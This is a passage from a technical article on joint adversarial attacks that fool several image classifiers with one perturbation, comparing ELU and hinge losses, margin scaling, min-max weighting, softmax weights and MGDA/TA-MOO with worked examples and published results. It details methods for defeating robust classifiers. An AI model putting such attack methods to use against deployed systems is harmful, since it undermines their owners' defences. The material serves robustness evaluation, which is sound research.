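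At the start, the two models' gradients in y cancel, as before. After two steps, model 1 is wrong and its weight drops to 0.61, so model 2's gradient has more influence and y begins to rise. By the fourth step, model 1's weight is so low that model 2's gradient also determines the direction in which x moves, and the search loses some of its progress against model 1.

The hinge fails here if the search uses the same sign-based steps. After 13 steps, the search alternates between (0.75, 1.25) and (0.5, 1.5) and never fools both models at once. Smaller steps don't help. Whenever model 1 is wrong, only model 2 contributes to the hinge's gradient, and the resulting step raises m₁ by four times the step size. Model 1 is never wrong by that much, because the search stops lowering m₁ as soon as model 1 is wrong, so each such step makes model 1 correct again. The same happens to model 2 when only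 model 1 contributes to the gradient.

This is a good argument for discounting fooled models without ignoring them. With ELU, model 1 keeps enough weight to counter model 2's gradient until its margin falls below about −1.1, which gives the search a buffer that the hinge doesn't provide while it works on model 2. Perdomo and Singer's theorem doesn't contradict this, because it assumes ordinary gradient steps, which keep the sizes of the gradient entries.

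ELU needs reasonably small steps too. With the step size of 0.5 from the last section, the search ends up alternating between (1.5, 2) and (1, 2.5), and one model is correct at each point.

### A case in which ELU picks the wrong point

The discount can also be too weak. In another constructed example, the attacker controls y and u, each between −1 and 1, and the margins are

m₁ = 1 − 1.1y − 2u

m₂ = 1 − 1.1y + 0.6u

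Raising y helps the attack equally against both models, while raising u helps a lot against model 1 and hurts a little against model 2. Fooling both models at once is easy, since both margins are −0.1 at y = 1 and u = 0.

But the sum of ELUs isn't lowest there. At u = 0, model 1 still has a weight of 0.90, so raising u lowers its term by 1.8 per unit while raising the term for model 2 by only about 0.54. It pays to continue until the pull of model 1, which is 2e raised to the power m₁, has fallen to the 0.6 of model 2. By that point, u is 0.552 and model 2 is correct again by 0.23. The table shows the lowest point for each function:

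| Function | y | u | m₁ | m₂ | Both models wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 1 | −2.1 | 0.5 | no |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 1 | −2.1 | 0.5 | no |
| Softplus | 1 | 0.726 | −1.55 | 0.34 | no |
| ELU | 1 | 0.552 | −1.20 | 0.23 | no |
| ELU(5m) | 1 | 0.093 | −0.285 | −0.044 | yes |
| Hinge | many points | many points | 0 or below | 0 or below | yes, except on the boundaries |

A better optimiser wouldn't help the plain ELU here, because the sum of ELUs is convex and these are its global minima. A sign-based search from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1 never enters the region where both models are wrong, and ends up alternating between u = 0.5 and u = 0.6. The hinge, which failed in the previous example, fools both models in ten steps.

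Neither function is always better. ELU fails when one model's margin responds much more strongly to the input than another's and the attacker has little room to fool both. The hinge puts the minimum in the right place but can keep pushing the input back across the boundary of a model it had already fooled.

### Making the discount sharper

In the ELU example, the attacker can reduce a fooled model's weight relative to a correct one's by multiplying each margin by a constant c greater than 1 before applying the function. This relative weight is the exponential of c times the fooled model's margin. At a margin of −0.5, it falls from 0.61 with c = 1 to 0.08 with c = 5.

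In the example, model 2 reaches its boundary at u = 1/6, where m₁ is −0.433. The minimum moves below that point once model 1's pull there is weaker than model 2's:

2e^(−0.433c) < 0.6

This holds when c exceeds about 2.78. At c = 5, the minimum has margins of −0.285 and −0.044, as in the table. As c grows further, both margins approach −0.1, the best margin the attacker can reach against the harder model.

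We can also derive a value of c that is always large enough. Suppose there are K models, and some input in the ball makes all of their margins −δ or lower. At that input, the sum of ELU(cm) is at most K(e^(−cδ) − 1). At any input where at least one model is still correct, the sum is above −(K − 1), because each of the other models contributes more than −1 and the correct one contributes more than 0. The lowest point must therefore fool every model if

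c ≥ ln(K)/δ

For two models and a δ of 0.1, this gives 6.9, which is safe but higher than the 2.78 needed in the example. With five models, it gives 16.1. The rule also works for nonlinear models, since the argument uses only the values of the margins. In practice, though, the evaluator doesn't know δ in advance, and the rule describes the lowest point in the ball, which a gradient search may not reach when the models are neural networks.

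Barron (2017), in *Continuously Differentiable Exponential Linear Units*, describes a family of functions that makes the effect of c easier to see. His version, CELU, leaves positive values unchanged and turns a negative value m into

α(exp(m/α) − 1)

where α is a positive constant. ELU(cm) equals c times CELU with α set to 1/c, so scaling the margins and lowering α in CELU give exactly the same search direction. Barron shows that CELU approaches the hinge as α shrinks to 0 and the identity as α grows without limit. The constant c is therefore a dial between the plain sum and the hinge, and the ordinary ELU is one setting on it, at c = 1. Nothing about joint fooling makes that setting special.

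Lowering the α in the original ELU instead would be a mistake. Clevert and colleagues multiply the whole negative part, eᵐ − 1, by α, so changing α changes the value at which the function levels off but not how quickly it gets there. It also creates a jump in the slope, which is 1 just above zero and α just below it. If α is 2, a model that is barely wrong gets twice the weight of one that is still correct, when it should get less.

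With a small α, the jump goes in the intended direction but doesn't solve the problem. In the example above, any positive α below about 0.46 puts the minimum exactly where m₂ = 0, because the jump penalizes model 2 becoming correct but adds little reward for pushing it past the boundary. An attacker who uses a standard software library should therefore check which version of the function it provides, and scale the margins if in doubt.

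A sharper discount also needs smaller steps. In the earlier example, ELU with c = 1 and a step size of 0.25 fooled both models, but c = 5 with the same step size fails the way the hinge does. The slack that model 1 gets before the search turns back is proportional to 1/c, so it shrinks from about 1.1 to about 0.22, which a single step can use up. With a step size of 0.05, c = 5 fools both models, but it takes about 50 steps instead of 14.

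### Logits have no natural scale

The choice of c matters because the size of a margin is partly arbitrary. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten doesn't change its predictions or its adversarial examples, but it makes its margins ten times as large. For an attack with ELU, this has the same effect as multiplying c by ten for that network alone.

Take two such networks, identical except that B's logits are ten times A's. A fair rule would give them equal influence, since the same inputs fool both. The influence depends on the slope of ELU and also on the margin's gradient, which is ten times as large for B. The gradient of A's margin has length 1 in this table:

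| Margin of A | Margin of B | Pull of A | Pull of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| −0.3 | −3 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| −1 | −10 | 0.37 | 0.0005 |

B has ten times the other network's influence while both are correct, but almost no influence once both are clearly wrong. In a set with other models, the attack would first concentrate on B and later do almost nothing to keep it fooled.

Real networks can differ by this much or more. Defensive distillation trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature T, then removes the division when the network is used. Carlini and Wagner explain that this makes the logits about T times larger, and their measurements confirmed it. Suppose an ordinary network is barely wrong, with a margin of −0.05. If T is 100, the matching margin of a distilled network would be about −5, and ELU would give it a weight of 0.007, as if the network were badly wrong.

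Positive margins also cause trouble. If the slope is the same for all correct models, no choice of function removes the factor of ten in the first row, so the evaluator has to put the models on a common scale before applying the function. Perdomo and Singer do this for linear classifiers by dividing each model's hinge by the largest value it can take in the ball, though their purpose is to keep every loss between 0 and 1. Multiplying a model's logits by ten also multiplies that largest value by ten, so the factor cancels. The largest value is hard to compute for a neural network, but the typical margin on unperturbed images is easy to measure, and dividing by it would cancel the factor just as well. In the CAAD entry, the weights were set partly by hand to balance gradient sizes, and two of the ten models got half the weight of the others.

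Once the margins are on a common scale, the evaluator still has to choose c. Running the attack with several values, such as 1, 3 and 10, is probably better than looking for the best one, and the larger values should probably be paired with smaller steps. Anyone can check a joint error by running the models on the input, whichever setting produced it. The evaluator can therefore count an image as a joint error if any of the runs succeeds, though the extra runs take more computing time.

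## Giving the most weight to the model hardest to fool

A regulator function such as ELU sets each model's weight from that model's own margin. A model that is correct by a margin of 0.1 gets the same weight as one that is correct by 20, although the second is probably much harder to fool. An attack can instead compare the models and put most of the weight on the one with the largest margin.

An attack fools every model when the largest margin is negative, so it can minimise that margin. Wang and colleagues took this approach in 2019 and published the final version in 2021 as *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*.

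### Turning the largest margin into weights

Their method starts from a weighted sum of the margins and treats the weights as a second set of variables:

minimise over x, maximise over w: Σ wₖ mₖ(x)

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The attack chooses the input x to make the weighted sum of the models' losses small, while the weights are adjusted to make it large.

Suppose three models have margins of 2.0, 0.3 and −1.5 on a fixed input. Each 0.1 of weight moved from the second model to the first raises the weighted sum by 0.17, and moving weight from the third to the first raises it by more. The sum is therefore largest when the first model has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, so the maximum over the weights equals the largest margin.

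These all-or-nothing weights make the search unstable, because they can switch from one model to another at every step. In the earlier example with m₁ = 1 − 3x + y and m₂ = 1 + x − y, the larger of the two margins is lowest at (1.5, 3), where both are −0.5. A sign-based search that follows only the hardest model never reaches that point, because model 1's gradient moves it from (0, 0) to (0.25, −0.25) and model 2's gradient moves it straight back, over and over. A smaller step size doesn't help, since the two moves are always opposites. Small steps that use the gradient itself instead of only its signs do reach the region where both models are wrong.

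Wang and colleagues steady the weights with a penalty for moving away from equal shares:

minimise over x, maximise over w: Σ wₖ mₖ(x) − (γ/2) Σ (wₖ − 1/K)²

The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. At γ = 0, the objective is the largest margin. As γ grows, the weights approach 1/K and the objective approaches the average margin.

For a fixed input, completing the square shows that the best weights are the valid weights closest to 1/K + mₖ/γ. With the three margins above and γ = 10, this formula gives 0.533, 0.363 and 0.183, which sum to 1.08. Subtracting 0.027 from each gives valid weights of 0.51, 0.34 and 0.16. With γ = 1, the first model gets all the weight. With these margins, the second model gets some weight once γ exceeds 1.7, the gap between the two largest margins, and the third does once γ exceeds 5.3.

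The penalty can also move the lowest point to an input that doesn't fool every model. It lowers the objective by at most γ(1 − 1/K)/2 below the largest margin. If some input in the ball makes all the margins −δ or lower, the lowest point is therefore sure to fool every model when

γ ≤ 2δK/(K − 1)

For two models and a δ of 0.1, this means a γ of 0.4 or less. This rule has the same practical limits as the one for ELU in the previous section.

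### The alternating update

The 2019 version calls the algorithm APGD, for alternating projected gradient descent. APGD is also a common abbreviation for Auto-PGD, an unrelated attack from Croce and Hein's AutoAttack package that adjusts its own step size against a single model. The 2021 version avoids the confusion by renaming the multi-model algorithm APGDA, for alternating projected gradient descent-ascent.

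Each iteration changes the input once and the weights once:

1. Hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the weighted sum of margins, and take one step of size α against it.
2. Project the new input back onto the perturbation ball.
3. Compute every model's margin at the new input.
4. Add β(mₖ − γ(wₖ − 1/K)) to each weight, where β is a second step size. The margin raises the weight of a model that is still correct, and the γ term pulls every weight back towards an equal share.
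5. Project the weights back onto the valid set by subtracting the same number μ from all of them and replacing negative results with 0. A bisection search finds the μ that makes them add up to 1.

Suppose three models start with equal weights, their margins are 2.0, 0.3 and −1.5, β is 1/50 and γ is 3. One update changes the weights to 0.368, 0.334 and 0.298. If the margins stayed the same, 50 updates would bring the weights to about 0.77, 0.23 and 0, close to the best weights of 0.78, 0.22 and 0. The weights therefore depend on the last few dozen steps as well as on the current margins, which prevents the jumping in the two-model example.

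Wang and colleagues report that a β of one over the number of iterations usually works well, and that the attack performs reasonably for γ from 0 to 10. The attack takes 1.31 times as long as it does with equal weights. They also prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the objective, at a rate of one over the number of iterations. The proof assumes that the gradients of the losses change smoothly, which isn't strictly true of margins, because the rival class can switch. Some models can also still classify the input correctly at a stationary point.

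### Results on sets of four networks

Their main test used four MNIST classifiers: a plain multilayer network (MLP), an all-convolutional network (All-CNN), the small convolutional network LeNet, and an enlarged version called LeNetV2. Both attacks ran for 50 iterations with an ε of 0.2. The table shows how often each network still classified the perturbed images correctly, and how often one image fooled all four.

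| Weights | MLP | All-CNN | LeNet | LeNetV2 | All four fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.05% | 0.07% | 41.10% | 35.03% | 48.17% |
| Fixed at the average learned values | 10.58% | 0.39% | 9.28% | 10.05% | 77.84% |
| Updated during the attack | 2.47% | 0.37% | 7.39% | 5.81% | 90.16% |

With equal weights, the attack fooled the first two networks almost every time, but one of the others often still classified the input correctly. The min-max attack's success rate was about one percentage point lower on the first two networks and about 30 points higher on each of the others.

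For the middle row, Wang and colleagues averaged the min-max attack's final weights, then ran an ordinary attack with those averages held fixed. This accounts for about 30 points of the 42-point gain. The other 12 points come from letting the weights change, either during an attack or from one image to another, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

Simpler ways of favouring the harder networks did worse. With hand-set weights of 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, chosen by knowing which networks were robust, the attack fooled all four on 74.34% of the images. Attacking only the two hardest networks lowered this to 29.32% because the MLP classified 60% of the images correctly, so a model that is easy to fool still needs some weight.

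However, the equal-weight attack was a weak baseline. Its loss was Carlini and Wagner's margin with a cutoff at κ = 50, which is close to the plain sum of margins. Just clipping each loss at 40 raised the result from 48.17% to 71.54%. Wang and colleagues didn't test ELU or a hinge that stops at 0, so we don't know how much of the gain would remain against a rule that already discounts fooled models.

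The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. With the same four architectures and an ε of 0.05, the min-max attack fooled all four networks on 84.36% of the images, compared with 73.29% for equal weights and 81.04% for the fixed learned weights. On a set that combined the MLP with three larger networks, VGG16, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, success rose from 70.54% to 81.17% with an ε of 0.03.

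The attack did better than equal weights in all 12 comparisons on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which covered four measures of perturbation size. The reported average improvements, 40.79% on MNIST and 17.48% on CIFAR-10, are relative increases. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was about 19 percentage points.

The same objective can work when the attacker sees only the models' outputs and has to estimate the gradients. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019) searched for perturbations that work across several combinations of model and image class. Its min-max attack did much better on the hardest combination than an attack that minimised the average loss, and succeeded on around 80% of the images in each combination.

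### How to read the weights

Wang and colleagues suggest that the weights show which models are more robust. On MNIST, the average final weights were 0.541 for LeNet, 0.303 for LeNetV2, 0.080 for the MLP and 0.076 for the All-CNN. The networks rank in the same order by accuracy on the perturbed images. LeNetV2's weight first rose to 0.45 and then fell to about 0.3 as the attack made progress against it.

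The accuracies come from the same attack that produced the weights, so the match between them isn't an independent check. Under separate FGSM attacks, LeNet and LeNetV2 again did best, but the All-CNN classified 51% of the images correctly and the MLP only 19%, even though the joint attack gave these two almost equal weights. FGSM is a weak attack, so its ranking could be the misleading one, but the weights don't establish which networks are harder to fool.

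In the two-model example, both margins are −0.5 at (1.5, 3), but the weights that keep the search there are 0.25 for model 1 and 0.75 for model 2. Model 2's weight is three times as large because its margin changes only a third as fast when x changes. Rescaling model 2's logits would also change its weight without changing its robustness. The weights therefore show how heavily each model's loss must count in a particular joint attack, which helps identify the bottleneck but doesn't measure robustness.

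Accuracy on unperturbed images is no better a guide. On CIFAR-10, the MLP classified only 55% of unperturbed images correctly, fewer than any other network. But it was the hardest to fool in both sets of four networks. With equal weights, it still classified 20% of the perturbed images correctly in one set and 26% in the other.

### A game between the attacker and the defender

Perdomo and Singer also give more weight to models that resist the attack, but with a different goal. They describe a zero-sum game in which a defender picks one model from the set, possibly at random, and an attacker picks a perturbation. The attacker's payoff is the probability that the chosen model is wrong. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

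The attacker may need to choose at random too. Suppose there are three models, and for each pair there is a perturbation that fools both, but no perturbation fools all three. If the attacker always uses the same perturbation, the defender can use a model it doesn't fool. But if the attacker picks one of the three perturbations at random with equal probability, every model is wrong two thirds of the time. The defender can limit the attacker's success rate to two thirds by also choosing a model at random with equal probability, since no perturbation fools more than two of the three.

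A random mixture is no help with joint fooling, because whichever perturbation the attacker draws, one of the models is still correct.

Perdomo and Singer find the equilibrium with an algorithm called multiplicative weights, which starts with equal weights on all the models. In each round, the attacker looks for the best single perturbation against the current weights. The algorithm then shrinks each model's weight according to how badly the perturbation fooled it, so the models that resisted count for more in the next round. With their settings of five models and 30 rounds, a fully fooled model loses about 23% of its weight in a round, before the algorithm rescales the weights to add up to 1. The final attack picks one of the 30 perturbations at random.

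In each round, the search minimises a weighted sum of the losses from the last section, which are max(m, 0) for two-class linear models and the bounded version for neural networks. These are called reverse hinge losses because they fall to 0 once a classifier is wrong, whereas an ordinary hinge loss falls to 0 once the classifier is right by a wide enough margin.

For five linear classifiers and three classes, checking all 243 (3⁵) combinations of predictions also finds the best perturbation exactly. On 100 MNIST images, the best single perturbation left at least one classifier correct on 30% of the images. Against the best random mixture of perturbations, the average accuracy of whichever classifier did best on each image was 16.8%. The gradient-based search with the same reweighting reached only 52%, barely better than the 55% from attacking the averaged classifier. So most of the shortfall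 in that test came from the search within each round, and reweighting didn't make up for it.

It did more against the five ImageNet networks, where 30 rounds lowered the same measure from 36% to 24.2%. The 24.2% is an average over a mixture of perturbations, so it doesn't mean that single images fooled all five networks 75.8% of the time. To look for perturbations that do fool all the models, an evaluator can still test each round's perturbation on every model and keep any that succeeds against them all.

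In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) study a more general game in which the defender also trains the classifiers. They argue that both sides need to randomise, and prove that approximate equilibria always exist.

### Softmax weights and a smooth maximum

Multiplicative weights depend exponentially on how badly each model has been fooled over all previous rounds. A similar rule can set the weights from the current margins alone. Replace the quadratic penalty with an entropy term, which is largest when the weights are equal:

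maximise over w: Σ wₖ mₖ − τ Σ wₖ ln wₖ

The constant τ is positive and plays the same part as γ. The weights must add up to 1, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to each weight has to equal a common constant λ:

mₖ − τ(ln wₖ + 1) = λ

Solving for wₖ and choosing λ so that the weights add up to 1 gives

wₖ = exp(mₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ/τ)

This is the softmax of the margins divided by τ. Substituting it back into the objective leaves

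τ ln Σ exp(mₖ/τ)

which is the log-sum-exp function. It is a smooth version of the maximum and is never below the largest margin or more than τ ln K above it. For margins of 2.0, 0.3 and −1.5 and a τ of 1, it equals 2.19. Its gradient is the sum of the margin gradients multiplied by the softmax weights, so the attack can minimise this one function and needs no separate update for the weights. In code, it is safer to subtract the largest margin from all the others before taking exponentials and add it back afterwards, because a margin of 100 with a τ of 0.1 would otherwise overflow.

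If log-sum-exp is negative, every model is wrong, because the largest margin is never greater than log-sum-exp. If some input makes all the margins −δ or lower, the input that minimizes log-sum-exp is guaranteed to fool every model when τ ≤ δ/ln K. This is the same condition as for ELU(cm) in the last section, with c = 1/τ.

The ELU and softmax rules are similar because, when all the models are wrong, the slope of ELU at each margin is exp(mₖ). This gives the models the same relative weights as a softmax with τ = 1. The two rules differ only while at least one model is still correct.

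In the two-model example, a sign-based search using softmax weights with a step size of 0.25 and a τ of 1 fools both models after 15 steps, at (1.25, 2.5), compared with 14 steps for ELU. In the other constructed example, where ELU picked the wrong point, softmax weights with a τ of 1 also fail, because the combined loss is lowest at a point where model 2 is still correct by 0.18. Fixing this requires a τ below 0.36, which corresponds to the earlier requirement that c exceed 2.78.

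### The same three margins under each rule

The table compares the rules on the three margins used above. The ELU slopes are divided by their sum so that they add up to 1. For the quadratic penalty, the table shows the best weights instead of those from the gradual update.

| Rule | Margin 2.0 | Margin 0.3 | Margin −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| ELU | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
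| Quadratic penalty, γ = 10 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Quadratic penalty, γ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

ELU gives the fooled model less weight than the other two, which both get 0.45 even though the second is much closer to being fooled than the first. Softmax gives the first model 5.5 times the weight of the second and 33 times that of the third. The quadratic penalty with γ = 10 spreads the weight more evenly and gives the fooled model more than ELU does.

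With softmax and the quadratic penalty, the weights depend only on the gaps between margins. Adding 1 to every margin would leave these weights unchanged, although the second model would then be correct by 1.3 and the third wrong by only 0.5. ELU would raise the third model's share from 0.10 to 0.23. An attack with softmax weights can therefore give too little weight to a model that is only just wrong if another is correct by a wide margin, and then has to return to it later.

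As with ELU, the evaluator should put the margins on a common scale before using any of these rules. The exact minimax objective is less sensitive to scale, because multiplying a model's logits by a positive number can't change whether the largest margin is negative, though it can change the steps the search takes.

The rules also ignore the directions of the gradients, so they would assign the same weights to three models whether their gradients agree or cancel.

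### When one model resists every perturbation

Putting the most weight on the hardest model can waste the attack's steps if no input in the perturbation ball fools that model. Suppose its margin can't go below 2.0. An input with margins of 2.0, 0.3 and 0.3 then has the same largest margin as one with 2.0, −1.5 and −1.5. The exact minimax objective has the same value for both, even though the second fools two models and the first fools none.

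With a τ of 1, log-sum-exp is still lower for the second input, at 2.06 compared with 2.31. With a τ of 0.1, the two values differ by less than a hundred-millionth, so the difference has almost no effect on the search. A small τ makes the lowest point reliable when one input can fool all the models, but it makes the attack worse at fooling the remaining models when no input can fool them all.

Wang and colleagues showed this drawback in a related experiment that used several images instead of several models. They looked for one perturbation that would make a single network misclassify every image in a group. For GoogLeNet and groups of ten CIFAR-10 images, the min-max attack raised the share of groups in which every image was misclassified from 0.40% to 2.40%, but the share of individual images misclassified fell from 59.01% to 45.46%. That second share also fell for two of the other three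 CIFAR-10 networks, but rose from 72.02% to 82.85% for LeNetV2. With groups of two, it rose for all four networks. The drawback is therefore not inevitable, but it seems more likely when the group is large and the attack rarely succeeds on every image.

Whether this matters depends on the goal. If the attack succeeds only when it fools every model, an image on which one model can't be fooled is a failure regardless of the others, and the attack wastes only computing time. If the evaluator also wants to know how many models a single perturbation can fool, the min-max result may be far below the true number.

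Attacking each model alone first is a sensible precaution. If a strong attack can't fool one of them, the evaluator can record the image as a probable joint failure and run a second attack on the remaining models. It is still worth keeping at least one joint run that includes the resistant model, because only a complete verifier can prove that the model can't be fooled within the ball.

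## Combining gradients that point in different directions

The weights in the last section depend on the size of each model's margin, but whether a step helps every model also depends on which way the gradients point. In the two-model example, where m₁ = 1 − 3x + y and m₂ = 1 + x − y, the gradients are g₁ = (−3, 1) and g₂ = (1, −1). The cosine of the angle between them measures how far they agree:

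cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖) = −4 / (3.16 × 1.41) = −0.89

The dot product g₁ · g₂ multiplies the gradients entry by entry and adds the results, and ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient. The cosine is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. When it is negative, the gradients conflict, and a small step in the direction that lowers one margin fastest raises the other. Here, subtracting ηg₁ from the input, for small η, lowers m₁ by 10η but raises m₂ by 4η.

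Even when the gradients conflict, a single step can lower both models' margins. For example, raising x by 0.2 and y by 0.4 lowers both margins by 0.2. Most methods for finding such steps come from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks and each task has its own gradient for the shared parameters. An attacker can treat each model as a task and adjust the input instead of the parameters.

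One of these methods, PCGrad, removes the part of each gradient that points against the other. In the example, g₁ becomes (−1, −1) and g₂ becomes (−0.2, −0.6), and a step against their sum lowers both margins. *DRIFT* (2026) shows that PCGrad can help a real attack, though all the gradients came from one model. The attack places an adversarial patch in the view of a robot-control model that computes its movements in a series of denoising steps, each with its own gradient. Summing the gradients of ten steps gave a success rate of 14.9%, and PCGrad raised this to 30.9%.

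Gradients from separate models may conflict much less. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2023) measured the cosines between the gradients of four image classifiers with different architectures and found averages between 0.34 and 0.44. Two unrelated gradients with 3,072 entries, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, would almost always have a cosine within 0.06 of zero, so these gradients were far more aligned than chance would explain. Their lengths differed widely, averaging 0.98 for one network and 7.35 for another. Bui and colleagues conclude that the main problem in joint attacks is domination by one model, not conflict.

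### When no small step helps every model

An input is Pareto-stationary if no small step lowers every model's margin at once. *Leveraging convergence behavior to balance conflicting tasks in multi-task learning* (2022) gives an equivalent condition, that some weighted sum of the gradients is zero, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. With two models, this means the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero.

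The test assumes that the input can move freely, but an attack usually ends at the edge of the perturbation ball. There, it is more useful to check whether any small step that stays inside the ball lowers every margin. In the two-model example, the plain sum led to (3, 0), where the margins are −8 and 4. Since x can't rise any further, every step that lowers m₂ raises m₁, so this point is Pareto-stationary even though model 2 is still correct. The point (1.5, 3), where both models are wrong, is also Pareto-stationary.

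Reaching a Pareto-stationary point therefore doesn't mean that the attack has succeeded, or even that the point is a good compromise. The survey *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) points out that when the losses aren't convex, as with neural networks, another point may be better for every task.

### The shortest combined gradient

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), described by Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, finds a step that lowers every margin whenever one exists. It considers all weighted averages of the gradients, a set known as their convex hull, and picks the shortest vector in it:

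minimise over w: ‖Σ wₖ gₖ‖²

Let d be the shortest weighted sum of the gradients, with the same limits on the weights as before. Its dot product with every gradient is at least ‖d‖², because if some gradient had a smaller one, shifting a little weight to that gradient would give a shorter vector. A small step of −ηd therefore lowers every margin by at least about η‖d‖². If d is zero, the point is Pareto-stationary.

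With two gradients, *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) solves the problem directly. The weight of the first is

w₁ = g₂ · (g₂ − g₁) / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

with values outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearest end. For more gradients, it applies the two-gradient solution repeatedly inside a standard method called Frank–Wolfe.

In the example, w₁ is 6/20 = 0.3 and d is (−0.2, −0.4). Subtracting d repeatedly moves the search from (0, 0) along a straight line and lowers both margins by 0.2 per step, so both models are wrong after six steps. But d is calculated without accounting for the ball. After y reaches 3, x keeps rising until the search ends at (3, 3), where the margins are −5 and 1 and model 2 is correct again. One solution is to save the first input that fools both models. Another is to leave y out of the calculation of d while the ball blocks it. The x entries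 of the gradients then cancel with the weights of 0.25 and 0.75 from the last section, so the search stops while both models are still wrong.

Taking signs causes a more serious problem. The guarantee holds for a step along d, but most attacks in a ball that limits each coordinate separately use only d's signs. In this example, a sign-based attack would raise x and y by the same amount at each step, which lowers m₁ but leaves m₂ at 1. It also ends at (3, 3), but never fools both models. With thousands of coordinates and gradients that mostly agree, a sign step will usually still lower every margin, though this isn't guaranteed.

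### The bias towards small gradients

Suppose two gradients are at right angles and have lengths of 10 and 1. Their shortest weighted average gives the longer one a weight of 1/101 and the shorter one 100/101. The weighted gradients then have lengths of about 0.099 and 0.990, so the model with the smaller original gradient mostly determines the direction.

With ordinary gradient steps, this is fair in one sense, since both margins fall at the same rate. With sign-based steps, most coordinates take the sign of the shorter gradient. The imbalance can be even greater when the gradients partly agree, because the shorter gradient gets all the weight if the dot product of the two is at least its squared length.

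Gradient length also depends on the scale of the logits. A model whose logits are ten times as large as a similar model's contributes ten times as much to a plain sum, but only a tenth as much under MGDA if the gradients are at right angles. Both biases are equally arbitrary. Dividing each gradient by its length before combining them removes this effect. For two models, MGDA then gives equal weights, and an ordinary step lowers both margins unless the gradients are exactly opposite.

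MGDA's bias towards small gradients sometimes helps. Under an untargeted cross-entropy, fooled models have the largest gradients, so favouring small ones partly corrects the flaw in averaged losses. Bui and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they searched for one perturbation that fools a single network on eight images. In two groups of eight they examined, the images the network still classified correctly had the smallest gradients. MGDA gave each of these a weight of about 0.18, compared with at most 0.034 for an image that already fooled the network. Across all the groups, MGDA fooled the network on 35.9% of the images, compared with 30.3% for equal weights.

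This hurts the attack when a model has small gradients for some other reason, such as its architecture. MGDA then keeps giving that model more weight after it has been fooled, because the rule doesn't use the margins.

### Favouring the models that are still correct

Bui and colleagues' solution, task-oriented multi-objective optimisation (TA-MOO), tells MGDA which models the attack has already fooled. At each step, it splits the models into those with an achieved goal, which are wrong on the current input, and those with an unachieved goal, which are still correct. It then penalises weight on the first group:

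Ω(w) = Σ wᵢ² + (1/u)(1 − Σ wⱼ)²

Here i indexes the fooled models and j indexes the u models that are still correct. Suppose three models have weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the attack has fooled only the first. The penalty is 0.6² + (1 − 0.4)²/2 = 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54. This is the squared distance from the current weights to the nearest weights that give the fooled model zero weight, which are 0, 0.5 and 0.5.

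TA-MOO adds this penalty to the MGDA objective:

minimise over w: ‖Σ wₖ gₖ‖² + λ Ω(w)

With λ = 0, this is MGDA. As λ grows, it approaches MGDA applied only to the models that are still correct. Bui and colleagues used λ = 100, which keeps some weight on fooled models so that they stay fooled.

The attack starts from a random point in the ball with equal weights and repeats these steps:

1. Compute each model's gradient and the dot products between all pairs of gradients.
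2. Check which models are wrong on the current input.
3. Improve the weights with ten small gradient steps on the objective above, starting from the previous weights. The weights are a softmax of unrestricted numbers, so they always stay positive and add up to 1.
4. Combine the gradients with these weights, move the input by the sign of the result, and project it back onto the ball.

The penalty is zero while every model is correct, so the attack begins as plain MGDA, with the same bias towards small gradients. When every model is wrong, the formula divides by zero, but a joint attack can save the input and stop at that point.

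The right λ also depends on the gradients. If two models have perpendicular gradients of length G and the attack has fooled the first, the best weight for that model is G²/(2G² + 2λ). With λ = 100, this weight is 0.005 when G = 1 and 0.16 when G = 7. The same λ can therefore give the fooled model almost no weight in one set of models and a sizeable weight in another.

### Experiments on four robust networks

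The main test used ResNet18, VGG16, GoogLeNet and EfficientNet, all trained on adversarial examples to make them harder to fool. Each attack took 100 steps with an ε of 8/255. For attacks using cross-entropy loss, the table shows how often one image fooled all four networks and the average success rate per network.

| Rule | CIFAR-10: all four | CIFAR-10: average | CIFAR-100: all four | CIFAR-100: average |
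|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 28.21% | 48.34% | 55.86% | 72.62% |
| Min-max | 35.75% | 51.56% | 63.70% | 75.44% |
| MGDA | 25.16% | 44.76% | 58.17% | 73.19% |
| TA-MOO | 38.01% | 51.10% | 64.89% | 75.85% |

Bui and colleagues repeated the test with two other losses, and TA-MOO fooled all four networks at once most often in all six comparisons. Its average success rate was highest in only one comparison, so its advantage is in fooling the networks on the same image.

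The comparison with plain MGDA is the cleanest because only the penalty differs, and the penalty added about 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10. TA-MOO's lead over min-max is less certain. The lead ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 points, and Bui and colleagues chose λ after trying values from 1 to 1,000 on CIFAR-10 but kept min-max's γ at 3 throughout. At λ = 1, TA-MOO fooled all four networks on only 29.14% of the images, fewer than min-max. Bui and colleagues also didn't test ELU or a similar regulator function, which is simpler and uses the same information about fooled models.

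The results for individual networks show why MGDA did badly on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Average gradient length | Average MGDA weight | Fooled by MGDA | Fooled by TA-MOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 7.15 | 0.15 | 39.06% | 49.55% |
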